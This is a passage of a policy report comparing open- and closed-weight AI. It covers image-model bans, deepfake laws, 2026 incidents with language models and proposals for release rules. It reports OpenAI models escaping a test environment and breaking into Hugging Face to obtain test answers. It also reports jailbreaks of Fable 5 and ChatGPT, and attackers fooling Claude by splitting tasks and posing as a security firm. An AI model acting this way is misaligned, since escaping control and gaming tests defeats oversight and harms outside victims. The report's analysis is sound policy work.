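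Civitai tightened its policy on 23 April 2025, and the next day someone copied many of the affected models to an archive site that publishes no content rules. In May, Civitai banned all models of real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Wang and colleagues found that about 12% of the models in their study remained available after a ban on the original site.

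*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 63%, for models that 4chan users shared through one archive. The two figures are compatible, because people have the most reason to link to an archive when the original is gone. The study concludes that sites should focus on checking models before publishing them. This is more promising than removing models later, because archivists have less to copy if a model never appears on a popular site.

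The bans probably still reduced casual use. The 5,000 models that reappeared on Hugging Face are far fewer than the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai, and many people will not search for an archive. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that the sharing of such tools on 4chan rose briefly two months after the ban, which suggests that some of the more committed users moved there.

Removing add-on files also leaves the base models in place. Wang and colleagues gave the adapted models' images an average harmfulness score of 3.42 out of 5 on the subjects those models were advertised for, compared with 3.07 for the base models' images. The difference is modest, though an average may not show how much an adaptation helps to reproduce a particular person.

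### Payment companies

Pressure from payment companies led within weeks to restrictions that Civitai's own rules had not achieved. Civitai's card processor stopped serving it on 23 May 2025, so users could no longer buy the site's virtual currency by card. That month Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, which it attributed partly to payment companies and partly to new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A second large site, Tensor.Art, then restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure.

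Pressure from payment companies worked because the sites need money, even though the files are free to copy. It has less effect on an archive that sells nothing, and a site can switch to cryptocurrency, as Civitai did. The pressure also affects lawful work. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes similar pressure on a site for independent games. People who support open weights because they distrust concentrated power have reason to worry when a few payment companies decide what artists can sell.

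### Criminal law on publication and on tools

The main American law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, with support from both parties, and Trump signed it in May. Politicians can therefore favour open weights and still want to punish people who use them this way.

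Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the law discouraged people from sharing such images. A week after the House vote, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos, closed when a supplier stopped serving it. The researchers examined three other sites. For each section devoted to fakes, they combined other sexual sections of the same site into a comparison that had followed a similar trend before the vote. They then measured how far the fakes section departed from that comparison after the vote.

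Activity rose on all three sites. One gained 737 posts a week relative to its comparison, another gained 103 in its section for AI-generated images, and 4chan's requests section gained 3,294. Two other categories on the second site showed no significant change. The 4chan result is statistically weak because there were only nine other sections to compare it with.

The study is good evidence that the vote and the closure did not quickly suppress the activity, but weaker evidence that they caused the increase. AI tools were improving at the same time, which would have increased posts in the sections for fakes but not in the others. Activity on the first site began to rise before the House vote. MrDeepfakes had averaged fewer than 200 posts a week over its life, so people moving from it could not account for most of the growth. The data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had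 to have a removal process.

Other laws focus on platforms and tools. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes. In February 2025 the British government proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool for generating child abuse images. The offence would target people who modify a model for abuse and leave general-purpose image models legal. Police would still struggle to find a file on a private computer, but identifiable sites and companies would have a strong reason to remove such tools.

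### What carries over to language models

Published weights are as hard to recall for language models as for image models, and in both cases a few people modify a model and many download the result. The record of image models also supports checking models before release over removing them afterwards. As with Grok, a company that keeps a language model's weights private can still operate it carelessly.

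Obstacles that discourage casual users are likely to help less against mass harm. Anyone with a suitable computer can make an abusive image, so discouraging casual users protects many victims. A biological attack requires skill and materials, and the few people capable of one are also the most likely to find an archived model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 casual attackers each have a 0.2% chance of success and 10 determined ones each have a 3% chance. The chance of at least one success is

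1 − 0.998^90 × 0.97^10 ≈ 0.38.

If bans on sharing sites stop all casual attackers and none of the determined ones, the number of attempts falls by 90%, but the chance of a success falls only to about 26%.

Misuse of language models can be easier to stop than misuse of image models. Someone with instructions for a weapon must still obtain the materials and follow the instructions, so controls such as DNA screening can stop an attack, whereas a fake sexual image can do harm as soon as someone shares it. Most people also use the largest language models through hosts, which can monitor requests and which depend on payment companies.

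The biggest difference between image models and language models is in how people learn about the harm. Victims of fake images can complain, and researchers can count models and posts, so governments could see that early measures had failed and try others. A rare and very large harm comes without such a series of warnings. Four years of experience with image models is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, and releasing first and correcting mistakes later is much riskier for a language model that might help cause one.

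## Incidents with language models, open and closed

The best-documented incidents with language models do not show that either open or closed models are safer overall. In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to switch off two closed models for everyone. In July, a closed developer's own models broke into another company, which then used an open-weight model to investigate. The person who attacked South Korean banks that autumn mainly used a DeepSeek model, but probably through a reseller that could have monitored the requests.

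### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know which model was behind the attack (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attack had come from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To test how well they could hack, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and turned off the filters that customers face. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

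OpenAI could have acted sooner. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. There is no public sign that they copied any weights, but keeping a model closed depends on its developer's security.

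Keeping the weights private did not prevent this breach, because the developer, OpenAI, was itself running the models with reduced safeguards. It did help afterwards, because OpenAI had records that identified its models as the source and could deactivate and encrypt the prototype. If an anonymous person had run an open-weight model on private machines, Hugging Face might never have learned where the attack came from, and nobody could have withdrawn the model.

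Although the breach was an accident involving closed models, it is also evidence about the risk of future open releases. It shows what a leading model can do without its refusals, and any open-weight model may end up without them. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, one about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol would appear between roughly November 2026 and February 2027. An open model that matches the prototype, which carried out most of the breach, would take longer.

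### The investigation with GLM-5.2

Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried leading models from commercial providers, whose filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines. By their account, the analysis took hours instead of the days it would usually have taken.

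A closed model could probably have done the same work if the provider had approved Hugging Face beforehand. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller access, and it added Hugging Face to the programme after the breach. The refusals therefore resulted from a failure to arrange access in time, which closed providers can partly fix. But vetting every organisation that might be attacked would be a huge task, and a victim not already approved has no time to apply.

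Running the model privately also kept the logs, which referred to stolen credentials, on Hugging Face's systems. No vetting programme provides this advantage, because a customer of a closed service still has to send such material to another company during an attack.

Hugging Face has a business interest in open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". In its own report, the company more cautiously advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, and says the experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Hugging Face has more hardware and AI expertise than most victims, so the case is weaker evidence that a hospital or small business could do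 the same.

### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected organisations for defensive security work. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

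Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the government had not ordered it to cut off Americans, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Its other models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives the order |
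| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops working, according to a log kept by Willison (2026) |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The controls lasted 18 days. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report by Amazon researchers had triggered the controls. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

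Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a model. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order removed very little hacking ability from the world, because anyone could still download Kimi. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. Its tests also do not fully answer the government's concern, since officials may have feared that a better bypass would expose the much stronger abilities that Fable's safeguards block.

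The legal basis was also uncertain. The department had previously advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls before the dispute over its authority was settled, which left it able to try the same approach again.

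Anthropic made concessions during the shutdown. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, and computing power for official research.

The shutdown is strong evidence that a closed model can be a single point of control. According to S&P Global (2026), an official later confirmed to Congress that one department had acted without a review by other agencies. Within five hours, people in every country had lost the model. Security teams that used Mythos 5 to protect their systems lost it too. The company and its government each had the power to cut off access, and the way the company's service worked made the shutdown broader than the government had ordered.

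It does not show that all closed AI has a single point of control, because customers could switch to an older Anthropic model or to a competitor's. The harm from losing one model depends on how much better it is than the alternatives and how hard it is to switch.

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, thousands of people would probably have had copies by the 12th, and the order could not have recalled them. People who relied on an American host would have had less secure access. Mayer Brown warns that the department's reasoning could extend to other companies that give foreigners remote access to AI, and hosts of open-weight models do that. Open weights therefore fully protect people's access only if they have their own copy and the hardware to run it, or can find a host outside the government's reach.

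The same power would have been valuable if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, because Anthropic could stop all use of the model, repair the safeguard and return the improved version to everyone. None of this would have been possible with published weights. So whether the shutdown counts for or against closed models depends largely on how well governments use the power. Anthropic supports governments having such a power, but objected that the government had used it without a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

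Some customers responded by looking for open-weight models. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of such models (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A downloaded model is a good backup, but The Decoder quotes Matthias Hein, a researcher at the University of Tübingen, warning that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing new open-weight models.

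### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

From late September 2026, South Korean banks reported a series of data thefts. Shinhan Bank lost information on about 25,700 people and Yegaram Savings Bank on about 43,200, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange*. The attackers mostly got into supporting systems, such as a service for loan brokers, rather than the banks' core networks.

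The American security company CrowdStrike linked some of the thefts to a person who used ARTEX, an open-source tool that automates security testing. ARTEX relies on other companies' models, in this case mainly DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running coding agents, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

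CrowdStrike judged that the attacker was effective despite fairly limited technical skills. This supports the concern that AI helps people do things they could not do alone, but it is only one case, and nobody knows how far the attacker would have got with ordinary hacking tools. The man whose details appeared in the attacker's files denied involvement and said someone had stolen his identity.

CrowdStrike's evidence covers only the early attacks. By 28 October the number of affected firms had reached 20, according to The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026). Regulators had detected scanning from North Korean internet addresses, but attackers can disguise their addresses. Attributing all 20 cases to one person or to DeepSeek's model would be a mistake.

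The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker's requests to DeepSeek's model likely went through a reseller, so the attacker probably did not run the model privately. If so, whoever ran the computers processing the requests could have looked for signs of abuse. Resellers can also hide their customers from the developer, and people can buy access to closed models in the same way. The main problem may have been that no company was checking for abuse, rather than that the weights were public.

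Some of the attacks would probably have succeeded even if every capable model had been closed, because the targets had weak defences and ARTEX also works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the attacker would have had more trouble. The filters that stopped Hugging Face from analysing an attack would probably have blocked some of the requests needed to carry one out, and the provider could have closed the attacker's account after repeated attempts. Such penalties are less effective with open weights, because a person banned by one host can move to another.

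It is unclear whether the attacker also used a Claude model. The Korea Times lists only DeepSeek, GLM and Grok, while The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) includes Claude. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, in which case Anthropic does not process the requests. If the attacker did use a Claude model, Anthropic had a chance to notice, but there is no public evidence that it did.

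The developer of ARTEX withdrew it from public release on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike published its report. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates* notes that people can keep using copies they have already downloaded. Ordinary open-source software is as hard to recall as model weights, so closing the model would not have made the tool easier to recall.

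### A spying campaign that Anthropic detected

Monitoring worked better in a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. It concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state was using Claude to break into about thirty organisations around the world. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

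The model's safeguards had already failed. The attackers split their work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping a security company with defensive tests. They got into a small number of the targets before Anthropic stopped them. Monitoring worked when refusals didn't because a company can look for patterns across many requests, while a model may be given only one harmless-looking task at a time.

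If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, the victims would have had to discover the break-ins themselves, perhaps much later. After the bans, the group could still have switched to an open model, but it would have been noticeably weaker, because open models lagged further behind closed ones in cybersecurity in 2025 than they do now. As the gap narrows, a ban from a closed service hinders an attacker less.

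Anthropic is the main source for this account, and it had reasons to present its monitoring as effective. Providers also miss misuse that outsiders find. In July 2025, North Korean hackers used carefully worded prompts to get past ChatGPT's refusal and make a photograph for a fake South Korean military identity card. Genians, a South Korean security company, uncovered the case, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated fake IDs to target South Koreans* (2025).

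### Why the public record is misleading

Counting known incidents is a poor way to compare open and closed models. Providers of closed models can find misuse in their own records, but misuse of open models on private machines is usually discovered only when a victim notices something or an attacker is careless.

CrowdStrike learned which models the Korean attacker used because the attacker had left files exposed on the internet. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes another campaign that security researchers found the same way in June 2026. More careful attackers are probably missing from the record, and they may be the most dangerous.

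Reports of crimes committed with AI may not identify the model, even when police make arrests. In October 2026, Seoul police announced the arrest of seven people accused of using generative AI to hack about 90 organisations and steal 8.2 million records. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* says the investigation began with a victim's complaint, but does not identify the AI they used. Without that information, such cases don't help compare open and closed models, however serious they are.

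The size of the bias could be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders uncover 5% of all misuse and correctly identify the model. Suppose also that closed providers detect 30% of the misuse of their own models and publish half of what they detect, or 15%. If the two kinds of discovery are independent, the share of closed-model misuse that becomes public is

1 − 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.19.

If closed and open models were each misused in 100 cases, the public would hear of about 19 cases involving closed models and 5 involving open ones. At those rates, equal numbers of public cases would mean that open models were misused nearly four times as often.

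That bias would disappear if closed providers published nothing, since the public would hear of about 5 cases of each kind. A company that reports misuse can therefore look worse than one that stays silent. Companies can also choose which cases to publish, and they have reason to prefer those in which their monitoring worked.

AI companies also choose whether to disclose accidents that happen internally. Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI identified itself as the source. Anthropic and Meta disclosed only in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Australia announced in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics site in June. Outsiders are likely to learn of such accidents when a victim can report them, and much less likely when the damage stays inside the company.

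## Proposed rules for release, and the evidence each depends on

The public record of incidents is too incomplete to guide release decisions, so most proposed rules rely on testing models before release. Nearly all the proposals would let developers publish most models. They differ on what should happen to a model that fails and whether to control the weights, the companies that host them, or neither. People on both sides of the dispute support testing, but tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Few of the proposals would bind a developer in another country.

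### Release in tiers

In a plan for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness depend on how dangerous it proves in tests. Government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and publish their test methods, and developers would have to show that a model is safe enough to publish. Most models would still be released with open weights. If a frontier model crossed a threshold but was valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, as with some collections of genetic data. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox without receiving its weights. If no kind of release was safe, the developer would not release the model.

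Giving weights to vetted researchers is the riskiest of the middle options, because a single leak turns it into a full release, as Meta found with LLaMA in 2023. Suppose 200 researchers receive the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

A sandbox largely avoids this problem but limits what researchers can study.

Thresholds also require experts to agree on what is dangerous. Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports on AI and biological weapons. Both found that attackers still needed substantial expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised biology tools and saw little urgency, while the RAND Corporation looked at general language models and warned that these models were approaching expert level.

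In November 2026, Tse and colleagues turned a similar idea into a procedure for developers, with three zones:

- Green: publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm.
- Yellow: release in stages, give access only to vetted users, or host the model while deciding about the weights.
- Red: suspend the release until a new assessment.

Developers would assess the most dangerous version of an open-weight model that a well-resourced attacker could make, and would set lower limits than for a closed model. The procedure is voluntary, so a developer that ignores a red result faces no penalty.

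The zone also depends on how well society can withstand the harm, so a model that is too dangerous to release one year may be acceptable the next. This is sensible, but published weights reach every country at once, so a developer should consider the countries with the weakest defences as well as its own.

Z.AI, which helped write the procedure, had already released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then to other customers, and finally as downloadable weights. This did not prevent misuse, since the attacker in the South Korean bank thefts used GLM-5.3 along with other models.

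The yellow zone works best if safeguards survive publication, but the evidence that they do is poor. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards. A staged release therefore mainly gives defenders time, and Commey estimates that even a year is usually too short if defenders are slow and attackers are fast.

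### The same tests for open and closed models

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants a compulsory review of all models, open or closed, American or foreign, before they enter the American market, and a ban on any that fail. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control, and would let regulators withdraw a model if later tests revealed a flaw. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist American think tank Third Way, would apply such a review to models above a certain level of training and capability. Anthropic also wants a capability threshold, which would exempt most small developers.

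All these plans assume that tests predict misuse. Nobody knows how often they are wrong, but even fairly good tests would let some dangerous models through. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of new models are too dangerous to publish, and that the tests catch 80% of those but also fail 10% of the safe ones. The share of dangerous models among those that pass is

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%.

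After 50 approvals, the chance that at least one dangerous model has passed is about 44%. A regulator that discovers the mistake can have a closed model switched off, but cannot recall published weights. At the same error rates, about 70% of the models that fail would be safe, so developers would often have good reason to object.

Zhang suggests making tests more informative by specifying the attacker in advance, including their skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. It would then be clear that a test finding no danger from a novice with one week is not evidence about a state laboratory. This would make results easier to compare, but testers could still miss some of the model's abilities.

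The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* argues that people modify open models so quickly that a federal test could be obsolete within days, while users would still treat it as government approval. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, and that this is no reason to exempt a model from testing, but he doesn't show that the test would remain informative. A better answer is to test the model after removing its refusals and training it for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That would cover many later modifications, though not new tools or methods.

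A compulsory test can also be weak in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the government's testing centre, CAISI, must evaluate models but cannot block them. Developers may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline, so the rule's strength depends on CAISI's capacity to finish tests on time. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held back the results for months. The official estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year, a small sum compared with the cost of training one leading model.

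Foreign developers might refuse to take part. *Regulate, Don't Ban* points out that China already screens AI models before companies offer them to the Chinese public, so Beijing could hardly object to the principle. American and British testers also assessed Kimi K3 within days. But without the developer's help, testers can't examine an open model until its weights are public, which is too late to prevent their release.

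### Open weights in return for antitrust protection

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, proposes rewarding companies that release open-weight models. American AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, companies that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Companies that did not claim it would not have to release weights.

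The trade works only if companies value the protection enough to give up weights for it. Current and former antitrust officials doubt that companies need it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission under Trump, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan, who held the post under Biden, also rejected the idea. But a Just Security article on antitrust uncertainty reports that company lawyers often stop researchers from contacting their counterparts at other companies.

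The government could reassure those lawyers without asking for anything in return. In 2014 it advised companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law, and it is reportedly considering updated guidance. But the 2014 advice does not clearly cover agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release models. Reassurance would therefore most help companies that want to slow down together, and they may be the least willing to publish weights.

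The published models would also have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so new that they gave away a company's lead. The Manhattan Institute admits that few models would meet all three conditions. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a company that published its leading model after a year would be releasing a model about eight months behind the best open one. A shorter delay would make the release more useful but leave less time to discover dangers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes such delays in general, but concedes that people understand the risks of older models better.

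An older American model could still attract customers who distrust Chinese ones. The institute cites a CAISI study in which attackers hijacked agents built on DeepSeek's models 12 times as often as those built on two closed American models. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested. This resistance benefits honest users, but it does not stop a criminal who controls the model from misusing it.

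Other proposals would have American developers publish models that are safer than their leading ones. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would require large laboratories to publish small models trained in a similar way to their largest ones, so that outsiders could study them. This would help safety research if findings about small models also apply to large ones. *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, instead proposes that America build the world's most capable open model and remove its dangerous abilities before release. Researchers have shown such removal only in models far smaller than Kimi K3.

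### Rules for hosts and labels on products

Governments could regulate the companies that host models for others instead of restricting the release of weights. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes starting with voluntary government standards for cloud companies and coding platforms, covering weaknesses such as hijacking and hidden backdoors. Federal buyers could then require suppliers to meet those standards. As a last resort, the Commerce Department could bar American companies from hosting particular Chinese models, under the powers it used to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. Those powers concern foreign adversaries, so they would not cover an equally dangerous American model.

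Controls on hosts depend on most serious misuse passing through companies that a government can reach. This is plausible for the largest models, since few people own the hardware to run Kimi K3, and the South Korean attacker probably used a reseller. It is much less plausible for models that run on a laptop. A rule that covered only very large deployments would also miss a criminal group renting a single server, unless the cloud company had to check its customers' identities.

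Hosts do little testing. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft's documentation now leaves safety evaluation of such models to the customer.

A disclosure rule would make companies tell customers which model a product contains. It would have revealed at launch that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model, and it would help customers find affected products when researchers discover a flaw in a model. It would do almost nothing against deliberate misuse, because criminals would not comply.

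Disclosure helps buyers only if they can find out how safe the named model is. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* calls labels meaningless without public evaluations. A label that gives only the country of origin could also mislead, since a company may have fixed a Chinese model's flaws or added new ones to an American model. Enforcement would rely largely on companies' honesty because, as Tse and colleagues note, people can defeat the current methods for tracing a modified model to its source.

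### Stronger defences in place of limits on release

*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that keeping weights closed may delay the spread of dangerous abilities but will not prevent it. It recommends building systems that stay secure even when attackers have capable AI, just as cryptographers assume that an attacker knows the encryption method. Özcan and colleagues want both limits on release and stronger defences, including national teams that track AI-enabled attacks, regular drills, and tighter control of laboratory equipment and materials.

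This approach assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought AI favours attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* quotes a colleague's account of a serious flaw in PHP, the software behind about 70% of websites. Developers quickly released a fix, but the colleague cites research showing that the companies most at risk spend too little on defence.

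Better defences are worth having whether or not the release of weights is limited, since they also protect against misuse of closed and stolen models. They are a weak substitute for limits on release where defence is slow, as in biology, or barely exists, as for victims of fake sexual images.

### One model under three proposals

Suppose an American company that has accepted the Manhattan Institute's trade builds a new model. With its refusals removed, the model attacks simulated networks better than any open model, but it helps a novice in biology no more than existing open models do. The three proposals would treat it as follows.

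| Result of the hacking tests | Framework by Tse and colleagues | Compulsory testing | Antitrust trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little added danger | May publish | May publish | Must publish on schedule |
| Danger that defenders could reduce with time | Defenders first, weights later | Pass or fail, depending on the limit | Must publish if the evaluator passes it |
| Danger beyond the limit | Suspend release | Banned from the American market | Weights stay closed |

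Under the framework, too much danger in one subject is enough to suspend a release, so a model whose hacking skills cross the limit would be held back even if it were weak in biology. A sensible compulsory test would work the same way.

The proposals differ most in the middle row. A staged release suits this model well, because software companies could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers got the weights. Under a pass-or-fail test, the regulator would have to choose between immediate publication and a ban. If the model were strong in biology and weak in hacking, a few months' head start would achieve much less.

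In the top row, the first two proposals let the company decide whether to publish, but the antitrust trade requires it to publish even if selling access would earn more. People who fear concentrated power should prefer the trade in that case.

If a Chinese company built the same model, the antitrust trade would not affect it, and the framework would matter only if the company chose to follow it. Compulsory testing could keep the model off American hosts but could not stop the company from publishing it in China.

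### Copies people have already downloaded

No rule can recall weights from private machines, so a ban imposed after publication has to target something other than those copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The two that MacCarthy identifies are sites such as Hugging Face, where people get the weights, and cloud companies, where they run them. He compares a ban to laws against guns and child abuse images, which governments enforce although some people break them. For facilities abroad, he wants cooperation with China on a few shared dangers.

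A ban on a released model would probably deter casual users more than determined ones, as Civitai's bans on image models seem to have done. Stopping a dangerous release is therefore much better than banning the model later.

Regulators would also have to decide which files a ban covers. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks what would happen to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved. A digital fingerprint identifies only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The ban would therefore have to cover modified versions, but a startup might not know that its model descends from a banned one.

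### Free speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights could violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The Atlantic Council recalls the government's attempts to control strong encryption in the 1990s and argues that regulators should focus on conduct rather than code. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules on encryption, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the rules unlawfully restrained his speech. The court withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled again. In 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

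That protection has limits. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The case for protecting weights is weaker than the case for protecting source code, since people cannot read weights to learn another person's ideas. A narrow rule covering only models that tests show can cause mass harm would therefore have a better chance in court than a ban on all open weights.

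A compulsory review before publication also raises a legal problem, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and to justify a refusal in court. If judges treated weights as speech, a testing agency might face similar demands. A strict deadline would then help the law survive, but it would let untested models through when the agency was slow. Rules for commercial hosts are probably safer legally, because they restrict a service and leave people free to publish.

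### Which proposals both camps support

Some developers that publish weights support staged release, as do some people who worry about misuse. Z.AI helped write a framework that could delay its own models. According to SmarterX, the American company Thinking Machines Lab proposes starting with monitored access and moving towards open weights only as the evidence allows. Mishcon de Reya, which doubts that secrecy works for long, favours different levels of access with real accountability.

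Better defences are even less controversial, because they do not require anyone to give up a model. Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter want defenders to have capable open models, and Özcan and colleagues want governments to invest in security. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) combines the two camps' concerns by asking the United States to make safer open models a national priority.

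Testing also has broad support, including from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MacCarthy, who calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea. *Regulate, Don't Ban* sees common ground with the startups that wrote to the White House in July, because they accepted "proportionate safeguards". But that phrase does not commit them to a test that could block a release. The Washington Examiner article opposes compulsory testing, arguing that it would lead to licensing and favour large companies.

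The antitrust trade offers something to both camps, but officials appointed by both Trump and Biden have questioned the need for an exemption. Bans have the least shared support, and even people who want to restrict Chinese models disagree about bans. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* expects a hasty ban to fail, but would allow restrictions on hosting once public tests show why they are needed.
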